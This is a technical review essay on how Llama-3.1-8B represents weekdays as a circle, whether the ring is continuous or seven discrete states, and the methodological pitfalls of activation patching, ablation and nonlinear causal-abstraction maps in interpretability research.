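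Two studies from 2026 moved activations gradually around the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B. Wurgaft and colleagues steered near the end of the model and saw the output change smoothly, while Gupta and colleagues steered near the start and found seven discrete states.

### A curve through seven averages

Wurgaft and colleagues put 49 questions, such as "What day is two days after Monday?", to Llama and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They chose a late layer so that the model would have already worked out the answer. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They did the same with the model's output probabilities, using coordinates in which Hellinger distance is straight-line distance.

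The outputs also formed a loop in calendar order. When the model answers Monday, it assigns more of the remaining probability to Sunday and Tuesday than to Thursday. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, describes "seven clusters" in both the activations and the outputs. The curve between the clusters is interpolated.

The researchers then compared distances between points in the two spaces. The table shows how well two kinds of activation distance correlate with distance along the output curve. Letters and ages form open curves because they don't wrap around.

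| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry, apart from scale. For weekdays, the correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence of a dial than it appears. Of the 91 points compared on each weekday curve, 84 were interpolated, and the test did not run any in-between activation through the model. Both curves also pass through the same seven days in the same order. If the days are about evenly spaced along each curve, the distance between two days is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them on both curves, so the correlation will be close to 1 whatever the points between days represent.

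In the idealised week, straight-line distances between the days would correlate at 0.99 with distances around the circle, because both grow with the number of steps between days. Llama's correlation of 0.89 suggests that its curve at layer 28 is uneven or bends out of a single plane, as it would if it included higher-frequency circles.

### Steering along the curve and straight across

In their steering experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues ran activations from between each pair of days through the model. They took 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line between the two days' average activations, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and then Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle some unrelated tokens became more likely than any day.

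In the idealised week, the straight path between two days fails because it passes inside the circle, further inside when the days are further apart. Its midpoint is 0.90 of the radius from the centre for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two steps apart, and 0.22 for days three steps apart. At 0.22, all seven days have similar scores.

Steering along the curve changes only the top 64 principal components, while steering along the straight line replaces the whole activation. The difference should not matter for weekdays, because activations from 49 prompts can vary in at most 48 dimensions. It could matter slightly for months, which had 84 prompts.

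To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers compared each steered output p with the nearest point q on the output curve, using

d = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

They accumulated this distance along the path, so a lower score means more natural outputs.

They also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 outputs evenly spaced along the output curve between two days, then searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line and could adjust 32 principal components. They used an R² score to measure how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, with the straight line as a baseline.

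| Task | Naturalness score, curve | Naturalness score, straight line | R², optimised path | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse test is persuasive because the search moved away from the line it started on and towards a curve it had not been given. These results are good evidence that the layout of the days matters for steering, but they would also occur if the days were seven discrete states. A path from Thursday to Sunday that must produce Friday and Saturday on the way has to pass near the activations for those days, so it will bend with the curve. The naturalness score can't rule out discrete states either. An output that switches abruptly from Friday to Saturday stays close to the output curve throughout, because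 a brief mixture of two neighbouring days also lies near it.

### Steps at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the parts of the circle between days have any meaning of their own. In ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", they moved the layer 2 activation at the day's token around a fitted curve in equal steps. They measured the effect on the output and on the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

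They avoided questions because a question about days pushes the model to name a day, which could make its behaviour look discrete. Day names had 74% of the probability at the position where the model answers such questions, but only 2% at the full stop in these sentences.

With equal steps around the circle, the output and the layer 28 activation changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew steadily from layer 3 to layer 31, so it develops inside the network. When the researchers steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly.

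Steps in the output would be weak evidence on their own, because softmax can create them. Suppose a model has no detectors or thresholds, and each day's logit is the dot product of the activation's point with that day's point in the idealised week, multiplied by a scale factor. The table shows Tuesday's share of the combined probability of Monday and Tuesday for this model.

| Position between Monday and Tuesday | Tuesday's share, scale 5 | Tuesday's share, scale 30 |
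|---|---|---|
| At Monday | 13% | 0% |
| One quarter | 28% | 0.3% |
| Halfway | 50% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 72% | 99.7% |
| At Tuesday | 87% | 100% |

As an activation moves around the circle, the same simple readout gives output probabilities that change gradually when the model is unsure and abruptly when it is confident. The steps in the layer 28 activation are therefore better evidence than steps in the probabilities, because softmax comes after layer 28.

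Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the day names' own logits caused the pattern. They removed 14 tokens (each day's name with and without a leading space) from the output and measured the steps again. The overall effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

### A map of sensitivity

Steering around the curve tests only one path, so to cover the surrounding area, Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly the layer 28 activation responds to very small changes at layer 2. They used the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each number in the later activation changes with each number in the earlier one. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures sensitivity to changes in all directions together. They calculated this norm at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from the centre, out to 1.6 times the normal radius.

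The map had seven areas of low sensitivity, one at each day. These areas extended beyond the ring like spokes, with more sensitive regions between them. The next table shows how many times more sensitive the later activation was between days than at the days.

| Model | Moving along the ring | Moving outward | Moving in a random direction | All directions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
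| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large only for movement around the circle. The map of spokes is based on the last column, so it shows a difference of 12% in Llama and almost none in GPT-2 XL.

Gupta and colleagues interpret low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces activations of that kind. They rely partly on *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, in which Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually mixed the activations of two prompts after the first layer. When the prompts had very different endings, the output barely changed while the mixture was close to either prompt's activations, but jumped in between. Models with random weights showed almost no jump, and the jumps became sharper with training.

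Jumps are therefore not unique to weekdays. But for prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", Janiak and colleagues found that a small model's output changed at a nearly constant rate. Two prompts that differ only in the day name also have similar endings, so the jumps between them need an explanation. Gupta and colleagues don't report a comparison with seven unrelated words, which would show how much of the pattern is specific to the week.

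Why these calm regions exist is also uncertain. One theory is that a model storing many features in overlapping directions has to suppress small errors while letting real features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by pushing activations along pairs of directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, and along mixtures of the two. They recorded how far they had to push before the later activation changed by a set amount, and fitted

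(x / s₁)ᵖ + (y / s₂)ᵖ = 1

where x and y are the sizes of the push along the two directions, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes needed along each one alone. If p is 2, the boundary is an ellipse, and the two directions have no special status. If p is larger, a mixture needs a bigger push than a pure direction.

They found p of about 2.3 for concept directions in six models, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. The effect is small, since at 2.3 an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger than either direction alone. They did not test weekdays, but the same test inside the weekday plane could help show whether the model responds differently to the seven days' directions than to others in the plane.

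### The hour of the day

A point between two days on the circle most naturally represents a time of day. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer 30 activations in the weekday plane. Activations for the early phrases lay towards the previous day, and those for the late phrases lay towards the next. They took this as evidence that the circle can represent intermediate times, although they noted that the circles they had found in ordinary text had nothing between neighbouring days. They did not change the activations to see whether the shifts affected the output.

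Gupta and colleagues found a small shift of the same kind in Llama. Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the circle represented every hour of the week evenly, each hour would take up about 2.1 degrees (360/168), and a time close to midnight would be more than 20 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points by similar amounts.

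About 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours lay outside the weekday plane. A random direction would have about 99.95% of its squared length outside the plane, so the plane contains slightly more of the variation between hours than expected by chance.

The researchers then tested whether the small shift affects the model's output. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. They moved the activation at the day's token up to halfway towards the next or previous day, which is up to 12 hours on a continuous weekly clock. The average predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute.

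Adding the off-ring part of the "late" minus "early" difference, scaled to the same length, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later, and subtracting it moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier. A random change had almost no effect. The result is convincing because the model can use information about time at that token and a change of this size is large enough to matter, but moving around the ring doesn't supply that information. Nobody has run the same test on Mistral at the layer that Engels and colleagues plotted.

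### Undecided between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday could instead reflect the model's uncertainty about which day is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves.", with five levels of preference between the two days. They read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop, which comes after both days.

The activations mostly stayed close to the direction of one of the two named days. They moved inwards as the preference between the days became more even. With an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than with a full preference for one day. For days two steps apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. When the preference shifted to the other day, most activations lay along that day's direction, and they moved outwards again as the preference grew.

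Averaging all the activations could have hidden this. If half lie towards Monday and half towards Thursday, their average falls between the two even though few activations do. The researchers therefore analysed the two groups separately. The pattern also held for five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

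Wurgaft and colleagues found a related result in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. They made the model less certain by asking it to count forward by up to 20 days. When they grouped prompts by the number of days to add, the averages formed a stack of circles in a curved, cylinder-like shape. Steering around a circle still moved the output through the days in order, but the output was less certain for groups that added more days. In both studies, uncertainty changes something other than the angle.

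### Day names in ordinary text

The prompts in these tests are artificial, and ordinary text might still produce activations between the days for some other reason. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the weekday plane, then examined the activations from the other 32,799 in that plane.

The gaps between days looked occupied at first, because activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, which gave seven activations with identical preceding text. When they subtracted the average of the seven from each one, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven separate clusters.

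Subtracting this average removes any shift that a context applies to all seven days equally, but it would not remove a rotation. Only a rotation could mean "slightly later" for every day, because moving all the points in the direction from Monday to Wednesday moves Monday forward around the circle but moves days on the opposite side backward. The researchers found that contexts mostly left the circle's orientation unchanged.

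However, the excerpts all ended in one of the seven day names, so the test could not find other words that might belong between them. Even if a word did fall between two days, that would be equally consistent with an eighth discrete state and with a continuous circle.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two steering experiments differ in both layer and token. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activation at the answer's position shortly before the output, while Gupta and colleagues changed the activation at the day's token, when many later layers could still sharpen or suppress the difference.

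Gupta and colleagues also repeated their measurements on the prompts from the earlier study. Steering the day's token at layer 2 again produced steps, and steering the answer's position at layer 28 again produced smooth changes. Steering at the day's token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering at the answer's position never worked before layer 18, but succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31. The two results are therefore compatible, because the model could treat the day in the question as discrete even if the answer's circle is continuous.

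Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments change the output directly, and they leave intermediate steps in a computation to future work. That limitation matters here because the model uses the day in the question in intermediate steps.

The case for seven states also has limits, most of which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations that a model normally produces. The higher sensitivity between days could come partly from how they drew the curve, since a real intermediate value might lie elsewhere. They also studied only one concept, and because a week has just seven days, discrete states are more likely here than for something like colour. They claim only that the space between the days has no clear meaning, not that the circle is an illusion.

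The evidence about time, uncertainty and ordinary text doesn't depend on how one interprets sensitivity. Together with the steps, it makes seven discrete states the better account of the day's token in Llama. This account also fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama adds days as ordinary numbers, because converting a day to a number requires only the identity of the day.

### Seven directions in one plane

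Both dimensions of the plane can matter even though the days are discrete. Later layers could score each day by the activation's component along that day's direction, which depends on both coordinates, and pick the day with the highest score. A point 20 degrees past Monday still counts as Monday, because Tuesday is 31 degrees further on. If the point moves towards the centre, Monday still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. The angle then determines the day, and the radius can carry how strongly the activation represents it.

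The shape of the sensitivity map also fits a comparison of scores better than it fits fixed thresholds. The spokes continue beyond the ring, as expected if a day's direction matters more than its exact distance from the centre. When Engels and colleagues varied the radius and angle in Mistral, the answers also depended mainly on the angle.

Seven directions in a plane can't work as seven independent controls, so an experiment that steers along one day's direction also changes the scores for other days. In the idealised week, moving a point by 0.5 along Thursday's direction raises its scores for Wednesday and Friday by 0.31 each and lowers its scores for Monday and Sunday by 0.45 each.

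## How subspace interventions can mislead

An experimenter who edits an activation takes the resulting output as evidence of how the model handles ordinary text. This inference can be wrong because a patch can change the answer through a route the model never normally uses, and because the answer can stay the same even when the edit removes something the model relies on.

### A direction that works when its plane does not

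*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described how patching a single direction can succeed by accident. In an example with two coordinates, the first, d, is 1 for sentences with some property and −1 for sentences without it, but no later layer reads d. Later layers read the second, o, but it is 0 for every input. The model therefore doesn't use either coordinate to pass the property on.

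Now take an activation at (−1, 0) and patch it from one at (1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The activations' components along the diagonal are −0.71 and 0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times the direction, which is (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The value of o is now 1, which no ordinary input produces. The output changes because d differs between the two inputs and o affects the output. Patching both coordinates instead gives (1, 0), so o is still 0 and the output stays the same.

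A direction that has a larger effect than the plane containing it is therefore a warning sign. Researchers can check for this by patching the plane as well. The risk is greatest for methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), because they train a direction to change the output and can settle on any direction that does. Principal component analysis doesn't use the output, and it would not pick out o because o doesn't vary.

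Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to". To predict the correct name, Mary, the model uses a signal about which name came first. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task, but the researchers used DAS to train one direction in that MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched along each direction between sentences with the two names swapped, and measured how far the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the patch's intended effect.

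| Part patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that three key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

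Patching the trained direction in the MLP had a far stronger effect than patching the whole MLP. The second row shows a more specific check. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction, with an even stronger effect, after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also found the problem in subspaces of 100 dimensions, so patching a plane instead of a line does not avoid it.

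The residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, possibly because other parts of the activation counteract it. Yet it passed the other tests. For example, it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the three heads that copy the name. A larger effect than that of the whole activation is therefore a reason for further checks, but it doesn't prove that the direction is an artifact.

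### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reproduced the main result. Interventions changed 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They consider the 4% a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 answers 91.6% of these prompts correctly. They also distrust the logit difference as a score, because it would fall by about 50% if the right name's probability fell only from 0.505 to 0.5025.

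That objection is weaker for these prompts, because GPT-2 normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Halving the logit difference is a substantial change, even if the answer stays the same.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the check in the second row of the table. Makelov and colleagues illustrate their argument with a small network that turns a number x into three neuron values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third neuron carries x to the output, and the accidental direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along either direction correctly changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues calculated that keeping only the part of the third neuron's direction that can affect the output gives 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect, so this good direction would count as an illusion under the check.

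The same calculation for the accidental direction gives 2.6, so the check ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling the remaining part to length one to make the problem worse, but the output then returns to 5 for both directions. Because this network outputs only one number, the remaining parts of both directions rescale to the same vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5. The check therefore can't identify the accidental direction, with or without rescaling. Patching the first two neurons together does reveal the accident, because the output stays at 1.

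The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of a model's mechanism. In the example with d and o, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new directions that both carry the property and whose effects on the output cancel. Patching only one of them stops the cancellation, which Wu and colleagues regard as a genuine discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is equally valid for their small network, but they argue that exact cancellation in so many MLPs would be surprising in real models. The result with random weights supports them, since random weights can't have learned a mechanism.

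Most weekday experiments change the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. They found no part of the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 that every later component ignores. The subspaces that Feucht and colleagues trained are the most likely to mislead, because DAS chose them for their effect. However, patching a plain sum of 14 into a months prompt produced February, and there would be no reason to expect an accidental direction trained on months to respond correctly to sums from another task. Engels and colleagues' weekday plane also outperformed the five principal components that contain it, but probably only because Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation in one of the two patches.

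### Activations that no prompt produces

Patching can also create an activation unlike any that the model produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves this for points in a disc of radius r by combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), lies outside the disc, at a distance of √2r from its centre. With enough patches, points can be moved outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

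In the idealised week, copying only the first coordinate from one day to another never produces a different day. In 6 of the 42 ordered pairs, such as Tuesday and Sunday, the two days share a first coordinate, so the patch changes nothing. The other 36 patches move the point off the ring, to between 0.22 and 1.40 times the ring's radius from the centre. For example, copying Monday's first coordinate into Wednesday gives (1.00, 0.97).

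Changing one axis at a time is the most direct way to test whether a model uses a plane or separate directions, but a failed patch is hard to interpret. If the patch doesn't produce a sensible answer, the model may need both coordinates, or its later layers may be unable to handle the unusual activation it creates.

Moving an activation to an unusual distance from the centre of the ring seems to do little damage by itself in Mistral and Llama. Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle even at twice the normal radius, and the regions of low sensitivity that Gupta and colleagues mapped in Llama extended beyond the ring. Interventions that move an activation to an angle between two days are more doubtful, because Llama was most sensitive there.

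An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers don't depend on what is unusual about it. For instance, if they use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 0.5 to 3 has no effect. A patch is dangerous when it activates a neuron that is inactive for all ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations* constructs a small network with three neurons and a score that is positive for class A and zero for class B. A common way to steer from B to A is to add the difference between the two classes' average activations. For one class B input, this raises the score from 0 to 0.5, so the steering seems to work, but the entire increase comes from a neuron that is inactive for every real input of either class.

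In the same network, the average of the two class A activations scores 0, so the network would not classify it as class A. An average of real activations may not behave like any of them. Several weekday studies also insert averages, but the inserted day often produces the intended answer, which suggests that those averages work well enough.

The researchers suggest two checks. One is to record which neurons are active before and after the patch. The other is to move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of real activations from the intended class and see whether the effect remains. For weekdays, each mixture would have to use activations from a single day, because a mixture of all seven days could lie at the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day.

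Earth Mover's Distance can also measure how unnatural a whole set of patched activations is. It is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. By this measure, patched activations from three common methods, including a version of DAS, were farther from natural activations than natural activations were from each other.

To reduce this distance, the researchers added a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. For a patch from Monday to Thursday in "Two days from Monday is", the target would be the average for real prompts about two days from Thursday. On artificial data, training with a version of this penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed above 99%. Subspaces with smaller distances also tended to work better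 on new classes. A small distance lowers the risk of activating a silent neuron but doesn't rule it out.

The largest departures from natural activations in the circle studies come from amplification. Feucht and colleagues multiplied the radius of each number circle by 10, and Levy and Geva multiplied their reversed digits by 19. Repeating the steering at intermediate factors would show whether the effect grows gradually from the natural size or appears only far outside it. Subspaces trained to do damage, as in the study of dates, raise the same problem because the training favours activations that later layers can't handle.

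### Backups that hide a loss

Ablation can make an important part of a model look unimportant if other parts compensate for its removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. Three attention heads normally help write the right name to the output. Removing all three reduced the logit difference between the names by only about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29.

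The loss was small because eight other heads compensated. Their combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed these eight along with the original three, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Removing only the original three would have made them seem almost unimportant.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each component twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the main heads:

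growth = (effect with the main heads gone) − (effect with the main heads present)

A backup has a large growth score, while an irrelevant component scores near zero both times. Ranking heads by this score separated the eight known backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the normal model reached 0.67. Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the main component is removed.

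High growth shows that a component has become more important, but not that it repairs the damage. The researchers therefore removed the three main heads and held the eight known backups at their original outputs so the backups couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

A similar problem could affect the weekday circle even if no backup switches on, because the higher-frequency circles also identify the day. For example, their radii might be a half and a third of the main circle's, and a model might score each day by a dot product over all three planes.

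| Circles removed | Accuracy | Lead of the right day over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.89 |
| Main circle | 100% | 0.23 |
| Main and second | 100% | 0.04 |
| All three | 14% | 0 |

Removing any one circle leaves accuracy at 100%, so each circle looks unused when tested alone. Removing all three lowers accuracy by 86 percentage points, even though the model only adds up their scores. Damage that exceeds the sum of the separate effects can therefore come from redundancy, even if the model doesn't read the circles jointly. The correct answer's lead in score is a better guide than accuracy, because it falls by about three quarters when the main circle is removed.

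Patching in another valid day avoids part of the problem, because a backup that responds to a missing signal is less likely to respond. But copies of the original signal that were already active can still weaken the patch's effect.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a variable such as the starting month occupies a linear subspace. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, requires only a reversible map from activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, such that interventions on both have matching effects. This map can be nonlinear, which might seem natural for a circle, since an angle is a nonlinear function of two coordinates.

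Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that allowing any such map makes the test meaningless. Under five conditions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
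- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that an activation identifies its exact input, and the third means that some activation will produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. A sufficiently flexible map can connect the two like a lookup table. A researcher could then get perfect scores both for the hypothesis that a model rotates around a calendar circle and for the hypothesis that it adds in base 10.

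The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but not that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on the Pythia family of language models, using the same kind of two-name sentences. The maps reached an IIA of 100% even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout the model's training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely and approached 100% only once its training was complete.

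This is a good practical reason to prefer linear subspaces, but Sutter and colleagues couldn't turn it into a formal argument. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. Feucht and colleagues' IIA of 98.7% for the starting weekday likewise exceeds Llama's accuracy of 92%, but the comparison is meaningful only if both figures cover the same prompts.

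Having only seven days also leaves linear maps a lot of freedom. If the average activations for the days vary in six dimensions, a linear probe with a constant term could put them around a circle in any of 360 orders, counting rotations and reversals as the same. Patching is a harder test because the later layers are fixed and the patch has to produce the right answer. But an eight-dimensional subspace of Llama's activations has more than 32,000 adjustable numbers, and Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on 3,584 pairs of prompts.

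The test pairs differed from the training pairs, but seven days and offsets of up to 14 make only 98 weekday prompts, so most test pairs must recombine prompts that also appear in training. Sutter and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the names in the test sentences never appeared in training, and their nonlinear map had a low IIA.

The equivalent test for weekdays would leave out one day. If later layers use the calendar plane, a plane learned from six days should also work for the seventh, whereas a table of six separate days should fail. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix passed a similar test on numbers left out of the fit.

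### Limits of scope

Feucht and colleagues studied addition only in Llama-3.1-8B. Wurgaft and colleagues used the same model for their main steering experiments, and Gupta and colleagues used it for most of their tests of discrete states. Where these studies agree, their agreement is partly about one model and may not extend to others. The seven discrete states, for example, were much less distinct in GPT-2 XL than in Llama. Nearly all the circle experiments use models with eight billion parameters or fewer, released in 2024 or earlier. Newer and larger models may do calendar arithmetic differently.

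The prompts are equally narrow. Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity on 140 prompts, made from 20 sentence templates with seven days each. They also collected thousands of web excerpts, but used those only to see where the activations lie, not to measure how later layers respond to them. The usual weekday task has only 49 different questions, so getting more data requires varying the wording or using longer durations.

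A small number of values also makes it hard to tell a smooth ring from a set of separate states. The twelve months or a set of 100 numbers would provide more values, but a result about numbers need not apply to weekdays, because a language model processes numbers of every size but rarely has to represent anything between Monday and Tuesday.

Finally, most experiments change one layer and one token at a time. A prompt of 15 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 480 places to intervene, and a negative result applies only to the place tested. Engels and colleagues changed the weekday circle at the day's token in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues studied addition at the last token in layer 18. To connect these findings, a researcher would have to change Monday to Thursday on the early circle and check whether the sum on the later number circles increases by three.
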